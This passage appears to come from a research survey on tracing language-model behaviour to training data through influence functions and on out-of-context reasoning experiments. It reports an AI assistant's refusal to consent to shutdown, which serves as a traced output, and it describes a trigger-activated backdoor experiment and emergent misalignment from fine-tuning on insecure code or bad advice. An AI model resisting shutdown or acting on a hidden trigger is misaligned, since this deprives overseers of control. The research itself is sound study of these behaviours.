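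Interactions, like the effects of removing single examples, don't show which mechanism the network uses. The product z_A z_B is consistent with a network that looks up the two facts in turn, and also with one that linked Alice directly to French during training, as Lin and colleagues believe their models did. Telling the two mechanisms apart requires looking inside the network or asking a question that the direct link would get wrong, such as one about a second city in Alice's life.

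## What influence functions find behind grammar, facts and reasoning

Researchers usually trace a language model's grammar or arithmetic to its training data by scoring examples one at a time with influence functions, even though this leaves out interactions between examples. Often the highest-scoring examples do not contain the model's answer. They may have taught the model parts from which it composes the answer. For example, "Alice lives in Paris" can supply a fact the model needs to answer "French". Or they may only correlate with the answer, for instance by sharing its topic or format, in which case the ranking does not explain how the model produces the answer.

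### From shared phrases to shared themes

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues searched for the pretraining text that most influenced the outputs of four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), the most influential text should express nearly the same thoughts as the output if a model splices together passages from its training data, but should be related to the output by theme if the model has learned more general concepts.

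One output came from a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to a shutdown. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared short phrases with the conversation, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its subject. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passage came from a story in which an AI called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. Similarly, for a maths word problem, the small model's top passage shared the word "clip" with the problem, while the large model's explained how to solve a similar one. The same English passages also had much more influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the shutdown conversation in larger models than in smaller ones.

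Most of the influence came from a small fraction of the training data, but it was spread over more than a handful of passages. The influence of any one passage was much smaller than the information content of a typical sentence. Anthropic concludes that the models were not reciting individual training examples word for word.

Even in these models, a passage on the same theme had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the output. Flipping their order reduced the passage's influence to almost zero. By this pattern, "people in Paris speak French" could support the answer "French" to a question about Paris, but "French is the language of Paris" could not. This is probably because language models learn to predict each word from the words before it, so the second sentence mainly trains a model to predict "Paris" after "French".

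These rankings suggest that the larger models abstract from training passages rather than splice them together, but Grosse and colleagues did not retrain any model without the passages they found. A story about a lonely AI could plausibly explain a model's refusal to shut down, but testing whether the refusal depends on the story would require retraining the model without it.

### Grammar without direct examples

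In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on grammar. Language models can learn grammatical patterns that are rare or absent in their training data, so other sentences must provide indirect evidence for them. To find those sentences, Dai and colleagues used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. For example, "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is grammatical, but the same sentence with "herself" is not, because the pronoun has to refer to the adults. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

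Researchers trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, varying only the random starting parameters. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they ranked the training sentences by their influence on the model's choices. They then used hand-written rules to remove the direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the phenomenon itself. They treated the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences, about 2.5 percent of the corpus, as indirect evidence.

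Dai and colleagues then deleted these sentences and retrained each model with the same starting parameters and data order. They tested the models on sentence pairs that were not used in the ranking. In control runs, they instead deleted 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency, or the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the pairs used for ranking. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the models got right for six of the phenomena.

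| Example (grammatical / ungrammatical) | All data | Without random sentences | Without similar vocabulary | Without indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey hasn't / haven't criticized Donald | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| Craig explored that grocery store / stores | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
| Adults who left Victoria noticed themselves / herself | 59.1 | 62.1 | 60.8 | 33.6 |
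| It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |
| Should I ever join? / I should ever join. | 31.0 | 33.0 | 22.8 | 3.7 |

For all 15 phenomena and all five models, deleting the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than deleting random sentences did. The average extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The indirect evidence was also specific to each phenomenon. Deleting a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while deleting another phenomenon's lowered it by 0.3.

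Shared structure explains more of this than shared words, which explain little. Dai and colleagues counted how many of the structural conditions in a phenomenon's rule each sentence met. For the 11 phenomena where this count could vary, the indirect evidence met the conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. In vocabulary, the indirect evidence was only 15 to 33 percent more similar to the ranking pairs than random sentences were, and deleting the sentences with the most similar vocabulary usually made little difference.

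One such sentence is "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." Like the sentence about the adults, it has a reflexive pronoun that agrees with the subject, but its subject has no relative clause like "who left Victoria". The indirect evidence for reflexive agreement across a relative clause also overlapped by 14.1 percent with that for verb agreement across a relative clause, compared with an average of 5.8 percent for phenomena in different grammatical categories. We would expect this if the model learns about reflexives from some sentences and about relative clauses from others.

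The result is much clearer than that of Luo and colleagues, who also deleted the top 2.5 percent of examples but found no reliable effect on abstention. They deleted only fine-tuning data, and their models may already have learned much of the behaviour from pretraining text. In the grammar experiment, Dai and colleagues could delete any of the sentences their models learned from. They also kept the starting parameters and data order fixed, which removed much of the chance variation between training runs.

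However, some of the evidence classed as indirect is direct. "It is not positioned to compete with those products" plainly shows agreement between "those" and a plural noun. The filter did not remove it because the rule for that phenomenon only covers nouns that appear in BLiMP, and "products" does not. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand to see how many direct examples remained.

The largest losses are also the hardest to interpret. A model that had only lost a rule would score about 50 percent, the same as choosing at random. A model that scores 6.3 percent nearly always prefers the ungrammatical sentence, so the deleted sentences must have been counteracting some other preference, perhaps for a more common word order. Even with all the data, the models scored only 31 percent on questions like "Should I ever join?", so they had no rule to lose. BLiMP builds its pairs from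 templates, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that when a model has not learned a phenomenon well, deletion may simply shift its preferences about those templates. The 8.6-point loss on phrases like "that grocery store" is smaller but better evidence, because the models had learned that pattern and the retrained ones still got most pairs right.

For five phenomena, the corpus contained enough direct evidence for Dai and colleagues to delete 60,000 sentences of it instead. This did less damage than deleting the indirect evidence, but the comparison favours the indirect evidence. They chose the indirect sentences for their high scores and the direct ones at random, and up to 87 percent of the direct evidence remained in the training data.

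The experiment validates the ranking of sentences as a group, but Dai and colleagues note that it does not show whether the scores predict the size of the loss. In the two cases where they deleted only the top 20,000 sentences, the extra loss was already about 60 percent of that from deleting 60,000.

### Searching for sentences known to matter

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) first identified training sentences that a model needed for certain answers, then tested whether influence functions would find them.

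They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For each of four grammatical phenomena, they trained one model on the full corpus and another without the sentences containing it. They did the same for facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, by removing sentences that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland. If one of the two names was fairly rare, they also removed sentences that mentioned it alone. They then selected the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and looked at the ten most influential training sentences for each item.

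Each sentence's score was its influence on the correct answer minus its influence on a wrong one. For the largest models, the best of three influence methods found sentences with the target property at these rates:

| Property | Share of the top ten sentences that had it |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% |
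| Words that need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore" | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, models trained on a mixed public corpus | 35% |
| Facts, models trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

Ranking sentences by shared words found reflexives 100 percent of the time, presumably because the sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun, so any sentence with the right pronoun scores well. Word matching beats influence functions on reflexives by this measure. But the deletions by Dai and colleagues suggest that sentences with the right words aren't necessarily the ones that affect the model most.

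Most of the top sentences without the target property contained partial cues. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" would count, because "his" also has to match "the boy". For "I'm not playing anymore", a sentence might contain a negative without a word like "anymore", or a word like "anymore" without a negative. These cues are plausibly part of the grammatical pattern, but Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain a model without them, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

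The cues for facts were weaker. With the Wikipedia model and one of the better methods, 66 percent of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names in a fact, and 19 percent mentioned both. Some expressed the right relation but about something else, such as "the capital of" followed by a different country. Of all the top sentences, 22 percent had no finite verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these mention a correct name, so they are also counted in the groups above. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such sentences to a scaling step that gives every sentence the same total weight, which makes a single name count for more in a very short text.

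A sentence that mentions only Poland could help build the model's features for Poland, which the model then combines with information about capitals. Or it could just make "Poland" a more likely answer to any question about a country, in which case it would be a correlate of the fact rather than a part of it. The influence score is high in both cases.

The deletion results show how hard it is to isolate a fact. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the supporting sentences and trained a new model, it failed on 261 of those 660 facts but still got about 400 right. Their filters may have missed some sentences, and a model can sometimes guess a country from the form of a name. It may also infer some facts from others.

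If so, the test leaves out those facts. It only includes answers that disappear when the supporting sentences are removed, and Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose properties that probably depend on specific examples. They acknowledge that a model may instead acquire a property through compositional generalization, in which case no filtered set of examples would fully isolate it. The recovery rates therefore come from cases that should be relatively easy for attribution. Even in these cases, most of the top sentences for a fact did not state it.

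### Procedures behind reasoning

A model can learn a general arithmetic method from examples that share no numbers with the question it is asked. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared the pretraining documents that influenced answers of this kind with those that influenced answers about simple facts. The study used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

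Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 maths questions. The 7-billion-parameter model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the 35-billion-parameter model solved linear equations. Both calculated the slope of a line through two points. The models wrote out their steps, and the influence scores were for the whole written solution. Ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining, so Ruis and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens.

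A document that influenced the answer to one slope question usually influenced the answers to other slope questions. Influence scores also correlated between questions within most of the other maths tasks, but rarely between different tasks or between factual questions. This suggests that the documents contributed to the method, which stays the same when the numbers change.

The similar wording of the maths questions could also produce such a correlation. To check, Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. But part of the correlation between real maths questions seemed to come from how the models formatted their steps.

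The influential documents also fit this explanation. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference between two y values by the difference between the x values and returns the equation of the line. A model that has learned this procedure can apply it to new numbers, even though the function was not written to answer any of the 20 questions.

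Ruis and colleagues also searched the top 500 documents for the answers. They found answers to 55 percent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. For the maths questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero. They counted an answer as found even if its steps appeared in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another, and both of the maths answers they found for the smaller model were split up in this way.

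This difference is informative only if the sample contained answers that could have ranked near the top. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents elsewhere in the sample with at least one of the steps, so the low rank is informative for arithmetic. For the slopes and equations, they found only three steps in total. Those two tasks made up all of the larger model's maths questions, so its score of zero is weak evidence about whether it would have used the answers if they had been there.

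Another possible explanation is that the models might depend on rare documents that contain the answers but were not among the 5 million sampled. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the documents they did find are relevant and the correlations are strong. It would also be odd for a model to need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

Individual documents also had less influence on the maths answers than on the factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. This fits the idea that the model learns a method from many sources. But for the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a greater share of the total influence on maths answers than on factual ones, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning just drew on more documents. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but warn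 that noise could also explain the result.

When Ruis and colleagues removed highly ranked documents from the data used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model for reasoning and reading comprehension, accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed random documents. This supports the scoring method in general. But they did not run the test on the pretraining data, so the claim that the slope formulas taught the models to calculate slopes is still an inference from the rankings.

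Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, used influence scores to design a new training set. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a mixture of maths and programming problems. The most influential examples for maths were mainly maths problems, but some programming problems also scored highly, and vice versa. Among the maths problems, those with symbols such as an unknown x helped programming most.

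They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths and programming problems with long written solutions. Hard problems of both kinds had the most influence on maths, while easy programming problems had the most influence on programming. So they replaced easy maths problems with hard ones and hard programming problems with easy ones. Accuracy rose from 10 to 20 percent on AIME24, a set of competition maths problems, and from 33.8 to 35.3 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

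These gains are small in absolute terms. The model solved three more of AIME24's 30 problems and about six more of LiveCodeBench's 400. The experiment tests a rule that Kou and colleagues drew from average scores, not from the scores of particular examples. It supports the idea that maths and programming share useful parts, but it doesn't identify those parts.

Kou and colleagues came closer to identifying parts by scoring individual sentences. They deleted a sentence from a worked solution and recalculated the influence of the whole example. Passages with a search for another approach after the correct answer had a positive influence on both maths and programming, although other researchers have described such searching as overthinking.

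### From training text to an attention head

Grosse and Ruis and their colleagues calculated their scores using only the feed-forward layers, which process each word position separately. Transformers move information between positions through attention heads. To calculate a slope, a model has to bring the numbers from the question into the formula, so the scores could miss documents that taught it to move those numbers.

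In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced attention heads back to the training data. They mainly studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Alice Smith" and later "Alice" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Smith". They replaced the loss on an output with a measure of how well a head does this, and calculated influence only through that head's own parameters.

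The most influential text for induction heads was highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and other code, database entries, and meaningless strings that repeated the same few letters. This makes sense because a model can predict repetitive text well by copying what came earlier.

Chen and colleagues tested the ranking by retraining four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, through the period when induction heads form. Ignoring the most influential examples, at most 10 percent of the data, delayed or weakened the heads, while duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Neither change had this effect with random examples. The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text rose and fell with the strength of the heads, which supports the long-standing theory that induction heads contribute to that ability.

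They also had a language model describe the patterns in the influential examples and write programs that generated new text with the same patterns. Adding this text to the training data raised the scores for induction heads by 10 to 16 percent in all four models. The new text shared the structure of the original examples but not their content, so this is good evidence that the structure is what matters.

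However, no small set of examples was essential. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the influential examples, and they continued to develop even when training used only 5 percent of the data in the key period. Chen and colleagues call the formation of the heads a "collective property" of the training data. Their results show that the influential examples mainly affect how quickly the heads form, although Chen and colleagues also describe these examples as necessary.

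The method can miss some influence when heads are composed. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records the word before each position. The induction head uses this record to find what followed "Alice" last time. Text that helped build the earlier head therefore contributed indirectly to the later one, but the calculation misses this contribution if it includes only the later head's parameters. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole path, but then they could not separate an example's effect on one head from its effect on the other.

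"Bob lives in Paris" got no credit in the path-kernel sum for a similar reason: it changed something that the calculation took as given.

### Parts or correlates

In the grammar experiment, deleting the top-ranked sentences did more harm than deleting random ones, so the top-ranked sentences did more than resemble the test pairs. The same applies to the repetitive text behind induction heads. These deletion experiments rule out the simplest version of the view that influence functions only find correlates. In both cases, the influential text also has a structure that could plausibly teach part of the behaviour.

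Other work supports the idea that models learn reusable parts from data that has little to do with their final use. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that language models learn better from language, code and mathematics if they first train on abstract, structured data. The abstract data contains no facts about the world, so the benefit can't come from answers or topics shared with the later tasks.

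In other cases, influential examples change a model's behaviour, but nobody can say what they contribute to it. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examines models that become misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice. Influence scores identified examples that made the misalignment worse or better when models were trained on them. Wrong and assertive advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence. The paper does not convincingly explain what made the examples influential, and it notes that the scores do not show how different types of example interact.

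That last limitation applies even to the successful experiments. Dai and colleagues selected their 60,000 sentences by highest individual score. Tailor and colleagues point out that this convenient shortcut ignores interactions between sentences. If a pattern requires two kinds of sentence, the list may well contain both, but it wouldn't show that the model needs them together.

The evidence for parts is therefore strongest for grammar and induction heads, where researchers deleted the text and retrained the model. For arithmetic, the documents with formulas make that interpretation likely but not certain. For facts, sentences that mention only one of the two names fit either interpretation.

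To test how the parts combine in the grammar experiment, one could retrain the model without the influential sentences that have reflexive pronouns, without those that have relative clauses, and without both, then compare the losses on the sentence about the adults who left Victoria. This would show whether the model needs both kinds together, can manage with either one, or learns something separate from each. Dai and colleagues always deleted the two kinds together, so their results are compatible with all three possibilities.

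## Out-of-context reasoning in large language models

Researchers must search millions of candidates to find the training sentences behind a grammatical rule. Experiments on out-of-context reasoning avoid most of that search because researchers invent a fact, write documents that imply it and fine-tune a model on them. They therefore know before the test which documents the answer depends on.

### Chatbots known only from descriptions

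In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One, Pangolin, answers every question in German. Another, Aardvark, responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. The training data describe these habits but contain no examples of them. In the test, the prompt gives a chatbot's name and a question, and the model has to answer as that chatbot would, without writing out any reasoning.

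GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, hardly learned to act on a chatbot's description from 300 copies of a single sentence about it. It got at most 6 percent of the answers right, compared with 2 percent before fine-tuning, and Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17 percent. Smaller models were worse than larger ones at acting on the descriptions, but memory was not the obstacle, since even the smallest learned to recall them in response to new prompts.

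Extra copies of a sentence are redundant because the sentence produces almost no gradient once the model predicts it well. A new wording still produces a gradient and may also change different features.

A harder version of the test split the information between documents. Some stated that a company called Latent makes Pangolin, others that Pangolin answers in German, and the prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best model averaged 9 percent, but with a particular prompt the GPT-3 models answered in German on most of the questions that called for it.

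Berglund and colleagues also ran a removal test. They fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-7B on all the descriptions and another on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin. They then trained both by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs it produces itself. A film review earned up to 1 point for being positive and 10 more for being in German. The English prompt named Pangolin but did not mention German. After 500 steps, the first model replied in German 88 percent of the time, while the second never learned to do so. The two fine-tuning datasets differed by less than 10 percent, so the descriptions of Pangolin were essential as a group, although the test does not measure the effect of any single one.

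After this training, the first model tended to reply in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. An influence function calculated from the finished model would therefore probably attribute this behavior to the rewarded replies, which strengthened it directly, and not to the descriptions that first led the model to reply in German.

Abduction infers an explanation from observed behaviour. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three chatbots. They then showed each model a conversation containing replies attributed to it and asked for its name. After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin, the German-speaking chatbot, at least 84 percent of the time, but it also did so 49 percent of the time with no conversation. It could not identify the other two chatbots, one that always answers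 yes-or-no questions incorrectly and another, Axolotl, that uses words beginning with vowels. GPT-4o mini showed no sign of abduction for any of the three.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers with more and more words beginning with vowels. A model that had already trained on the description of Axolotl reached a 50 percent share of such words after four rounds, compared with seven for a model without the description. The description changed how much the model learned from later examples, and separate scores for the description and the examples cannot capture that interaction. It is less clear whether the model had worked out that it was Axolotl, because after the second round it generally called itself Axolotl less often, even as it behaved more like Axolotl.

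### Retraining with and without a statement

Meinke and Evans measured how statements affect a model when they conflict with its training examples. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on conversations in which an assistant gives advice about broken objects but refuses to give advice about body parts. They trained other copies on the same conversations plus statements about items that the conversations left out, such as a statement that the assistant should answer questions about a certain body part. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different items.

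On average, the statements moved the log odds of giving advice by 0.58 in the direction they described, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. This multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a 1 percent chance of advice becomes slightly less than 2 percent (Meinke and Evans give 3 percent). The effect is real but has little practical importance.

Their second experiment used short profiles of teachers. In the training examples, 80 percent of teachers from European countries were men and 80 percent of those from African countries were women, or the reverse. Statements then described countries that the examples left out. One statement was that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. The table shows how far the statements shifted the log odds of the teacher's gender.

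| Version of the test | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and prompt both name the country | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| Prompt names the capital instead | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Statement names only cities, prompt names the country | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Statement avoids the words "male" and "female" | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Profile gives the teacher's name before the gender | not tested | 0.87 |

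The effect persisted after every change that made it harder to match words between the statement and the output. Meinke and Evans consider this evidence of rudimentary reasoning. We would also expect it from a kernel that assigns high similarity to "Rome" and "Italy", and to "women" and "female", so the effect could still come from matching learned features, though not from matching words. Model size made surprisingly little difference. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 0.4 billion parameters, shifted by 0.31 in the first version of the test, compared with 0.52 for a model more than 400 times larger.

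Meinke and Evans also tried adding statements that correctly described the countries in the examples. These statements contain no information about Italy, yet for all six models they strengthened the effect of the statements about countries like Italy. In a GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters, the shift grew from 0.18 to 0.56. A plausible reason is that the models learned that such statements predict the profiles. If so, the accurate statements affect the answer about Italy by increasing the effect of another statement. The evidence is mixed, though, because the extra statements did not help in the experiment on medical advice.

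Meinke and Evans retrained the models and so measured the effects that attribution methods try to predict. But each comparison gives one number for a whole group of statements, so it doesn't show how much each statement contributed.

### Facts that no training example states

In *Connecting the Dots*, the training data contains no statement of the fact that could be removed. Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 distances and compass directions for each of five cities, which were identified only by code numbers, and added noise to the distances. When asked which city a code number stood for, the model answered correctly 56 percent of the time on average. When it had to choose a typical food and the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct option an average probability of 57 percent.

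In another task, the model trained on inputs and outputs of 19 functions with random six-letter names. It could then write computer code for most of the simple functions, such as "divide by three and round down", which turns 19 into 6, and could often work out the input from the output. It also learned functions with large constants, such as adding 883, which it had probably not seen often in pretraining. It struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. It did even worse when it had to apply one of the functions to the result of another, beating the baseline by only 6 percentage points, even though training had included such combinations of other functions.

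A third task used coins with different biases. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time from one that does so 70 percent of the time with 90 percent confidence, but each training example contained only individual outcomes. The models were not good at stating the bias, but those trained on the 80 percent coin gave a higher probability to the answer "0.8". The difference was large enough for Treutlein and colleagues to identify the coin correctly for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

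GPT-3.5 did much worse when it had up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt and had to answer immediately than it did after fine-tuning. It essentially failed on the city and coin tasks, and going from 10 examples to 200 made little or no difference. The fine-tuned model is therefore unlikely to answer questions by recalling its training examples and reasoning from them. More likely, it forms the conclusion during fine-tuning, one update at a time.

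These results show that the ability exists, but not how strong it is in current models. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. Greenblatt found in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* that newer models combine facts from pretraining much more reliably than GPT-4 when answering two-hop questions. Later fine-tuning experiments have produced broader inferences. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes work by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained on insecure code could report that its code was insecure, and another trained to use 19th-century names for birds began to act as if it came from that century.

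The hidden city result is hard to explain one example at a time, partly because no single distance identifies Paris. A person who read the ten highest-ranked distances would learn little about why the model answered "Paris", because thousands of similar examples support the same answer.

The other difficulty is that the fine-tuning answers are distances and directions, never the word "Paris". The last-layer sum therefore counts them against "Paris", as it counted "Alice lives in Paris" against "French", although a path-kernel sum can give them positive credit. But the model learned during pretraining to link a set of distances to a place on the map, and that place to its name and its food. A sum over the fine-tuning data includes pretraining only through the initial model and the kernel.

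### One vector added to the model

The first of these difficulties is less serious than it looks, because weak evidence can add up exactly. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70 or 80 percent of the time. Every head adds 0.13 to the log odds in favour of 80 percent, and every tail subtracts 0.41. After 80 heads and 20 tails, the total is about 2.6, or odds of about 13 to 1. The sum fully accounts for the conclusion, even though no single flip reveals the bias. Distances add up in the same way if the candidates are a fixed list of cities and the measurement errors are independent. Each distance raises the log odds of the cities it fits and lowers those of the others.

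Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning can do something similar inside a language model. They repeated the tasks with hidden cities and functions on Gemma 3 12B. They also used a task in which the model learns to choose the risky option, or the safe one, in scenarios that do not label the options. The model passes the test if it can then describe itself as risk-taking or cautious.

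Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model with low-rank adaptation and examined what this added to its activations, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. They restricted the adaptation to a single layer and compared the vectors it added at 20 positions in a training example with those at 20 positions in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the vectors lay along the same line, with cosine similarities close to 1 or −1, although the adaptation could have added a different vector for each piece of text.

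They then discarded the adaptation and added only this shared vector to the original model. On the function task, this produced out-of-context reasoning, though less reliably than the full adaptation. Finally, they trained a vector from scratch, keeping the rest of the model fixed. In the tasks with cities, functions, and risky or safe choices, this vector did at least as well as low-rank adaptation.

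The vector for safe behaviour was also partly interpretable. Wang and colleagues looked for the words whose scores it would raise most if sent directly to the model's output. The top ten included "cautious", "lowering", and words for "reduce" in Chinese, Kannada and Russian. The vectors for the other tasks had no such obvious meaning.

If training changes only one vector v, the additive account has a simple basis. Starting from zero, plain gradient descent makes v the sum of the steps that the examples caused:

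v = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ

For a small v, the output for an input x changes by approximately

∇f(x)·v = ∇f(x)·v₁ + ∇f(x)·v₂ + … + ∇f(x)·vₙ

where ∇f(x) is now the gradient with respect to v alone. Each step vᵢ is a weight times the gradient for a training example, so this is a representer-style decomposition. If thousands of distances all push v in roughly the same direction, their contributions add up to the answer "Paris", and it doesn't matter that each one is small. (Wang and colleagues used a version of Adam, whose steps also depend on earlier gradients, so for their vectors the division among examples is less clean.)

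Whether this sum also predicts the effect of removing examples depends on how far training has gone. For example, suppose v is a number that starts at 0 and should reach 1. The model sees 100 examples once each, and each example moves v by a fraction η of the remaining distance to 1.

| η | Final v | Final v with half the examples deleted | Credit to the first ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.049 | 10% |
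| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 65% |

With small steps, deleting half the examples roughly halves v, as the sum predicts. With large steps, v stays almost the same because the remaining examples contribute more, and most of the sum comes from whichever examples came first. The contributions add up to v in both cases. Wang and colleagues' results support the idea of a shared push, but they did not remove training examples, so their results do not show which case is closer to theirs.

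### Where the explanation fits less well

For the cities and functions, Wang and colleagues added the trained vector only where the code name appeared in the text. The vector is therefore more like a meaning for a new word than a change in the model's general disposition. This explanation is still simple, but it relies on the code name to mark where the fact belongs. Treutlein and colleagues had also tested a task without names, in which the examples came from a mixture of two functions. GPT-3.5 identified the functions more often than the baseline, but still performed poorly.

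When Wang and colleagues applied low-rank adaptation to every layer instead of just one, the model almost completely failed the out-of-context tests on cities and functions. So for those tasks, the one-vector explanation comes from models they had fine-tuned at only one layer. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's service and had no access to the training algorithm or the models' internals. Their models may have learned the cities in the same way, but nobody has been able to check.

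In the backdoor task, the model has to choose the risky option only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that adding a single vector at the last position was enough to teach this, which is surprising because the vector is the same whether or not the trigger is present. On new examples of the same kind, the model followed the trigger almost perfectly. Preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changes what the last position attends to, so that it picks up information from the trigger when there is one. When Wang and colleagues restored the original attention queries, which determine what each position attends to, the trigger stopped working. However, neither the vector nor low-rank adaptation enabled the model to report that it had a backdoor, and both did worse on that test than the original model. The task therefore shows that a fixed vector can produce behavior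 that depends on a trigger, but not that it can explain out-of-context reasoning about backdoors.

In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues restrict training in a similar way. They introduce new symbols, train only the vectors that represent them on statements such as a < b and b < c, and test the model on relations it has not seen, such as a < c. Everything the model learns from the statements is therefore stored in the new vectors. The rest of the network, which determines how those vectors combine, keeps its pretrained weights.

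### Why the push has its meaning

A sum over the fine-tuning examples can explain how v came to point in a certain direction, but not why adding v makes the model answer "Paris". Similarly, the coins put into a vending machine explain why the total reached the price of a drink, but explaining why a drink came out requires knowing how the machine works.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents the hidden concept and has circuits that use it for many purposes, so fine-tuning only has to find a direction that activates this representation. On this view, the model can name the city's food after training on distances because pretraining had already connected both the food and the distances to the city. In the one-layer model that Huang and colleagues analysed, by contrast, the training facts created the shared features.

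The trained vectors give some support to the idea that a vector's meaning depends on the rest of the network. An obvious candidate for the vector is the difference between the model's activations for a real name, such as "London", and those for its code name. Adding this difference worked well in early layers, but the trained vectors were usually very different from it, and retraining with another random seed often gave a vector with a low similarity to the first. Since vectors in such different directions can lead to the same answers, the direction alone is not enough to determine what a vector means. The later layers have to respond to these directions in the same way, at least in the respects that matter for the task.

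In another run on the same distances, each example could push v in a different direction than in the first, and the model could still answer "Paris". A list of contributions would therefore describe only one run, though in both runs the connection between the contributions and the city would depend on pretraining.

### Attributing a concept instead of an output

If fine-tuning acts on a direction inside the model, we can ask which training examples push the model along it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, do this by changing what the influence formula measures. They choose a direction v for a concept such as "evil", for example by comparing the model's activations in evil and ordinary responses. The activation of the concept for an input x is v·a(x), where a(x) is the list of activations at a chosen layer. Putting this in place of the output gives

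predicted change in v·a(x) = (1/n) ∇(v·a(x))·H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(w)

when someone deletes example i. As in the work by Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC approximates the Hessian.

The main test case was emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many other situations. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may also give malicious answers to ordinary questions. Emergent misalignment is hard to analyse with influence functions that start from a single output because the behaviour has no fixed wording.

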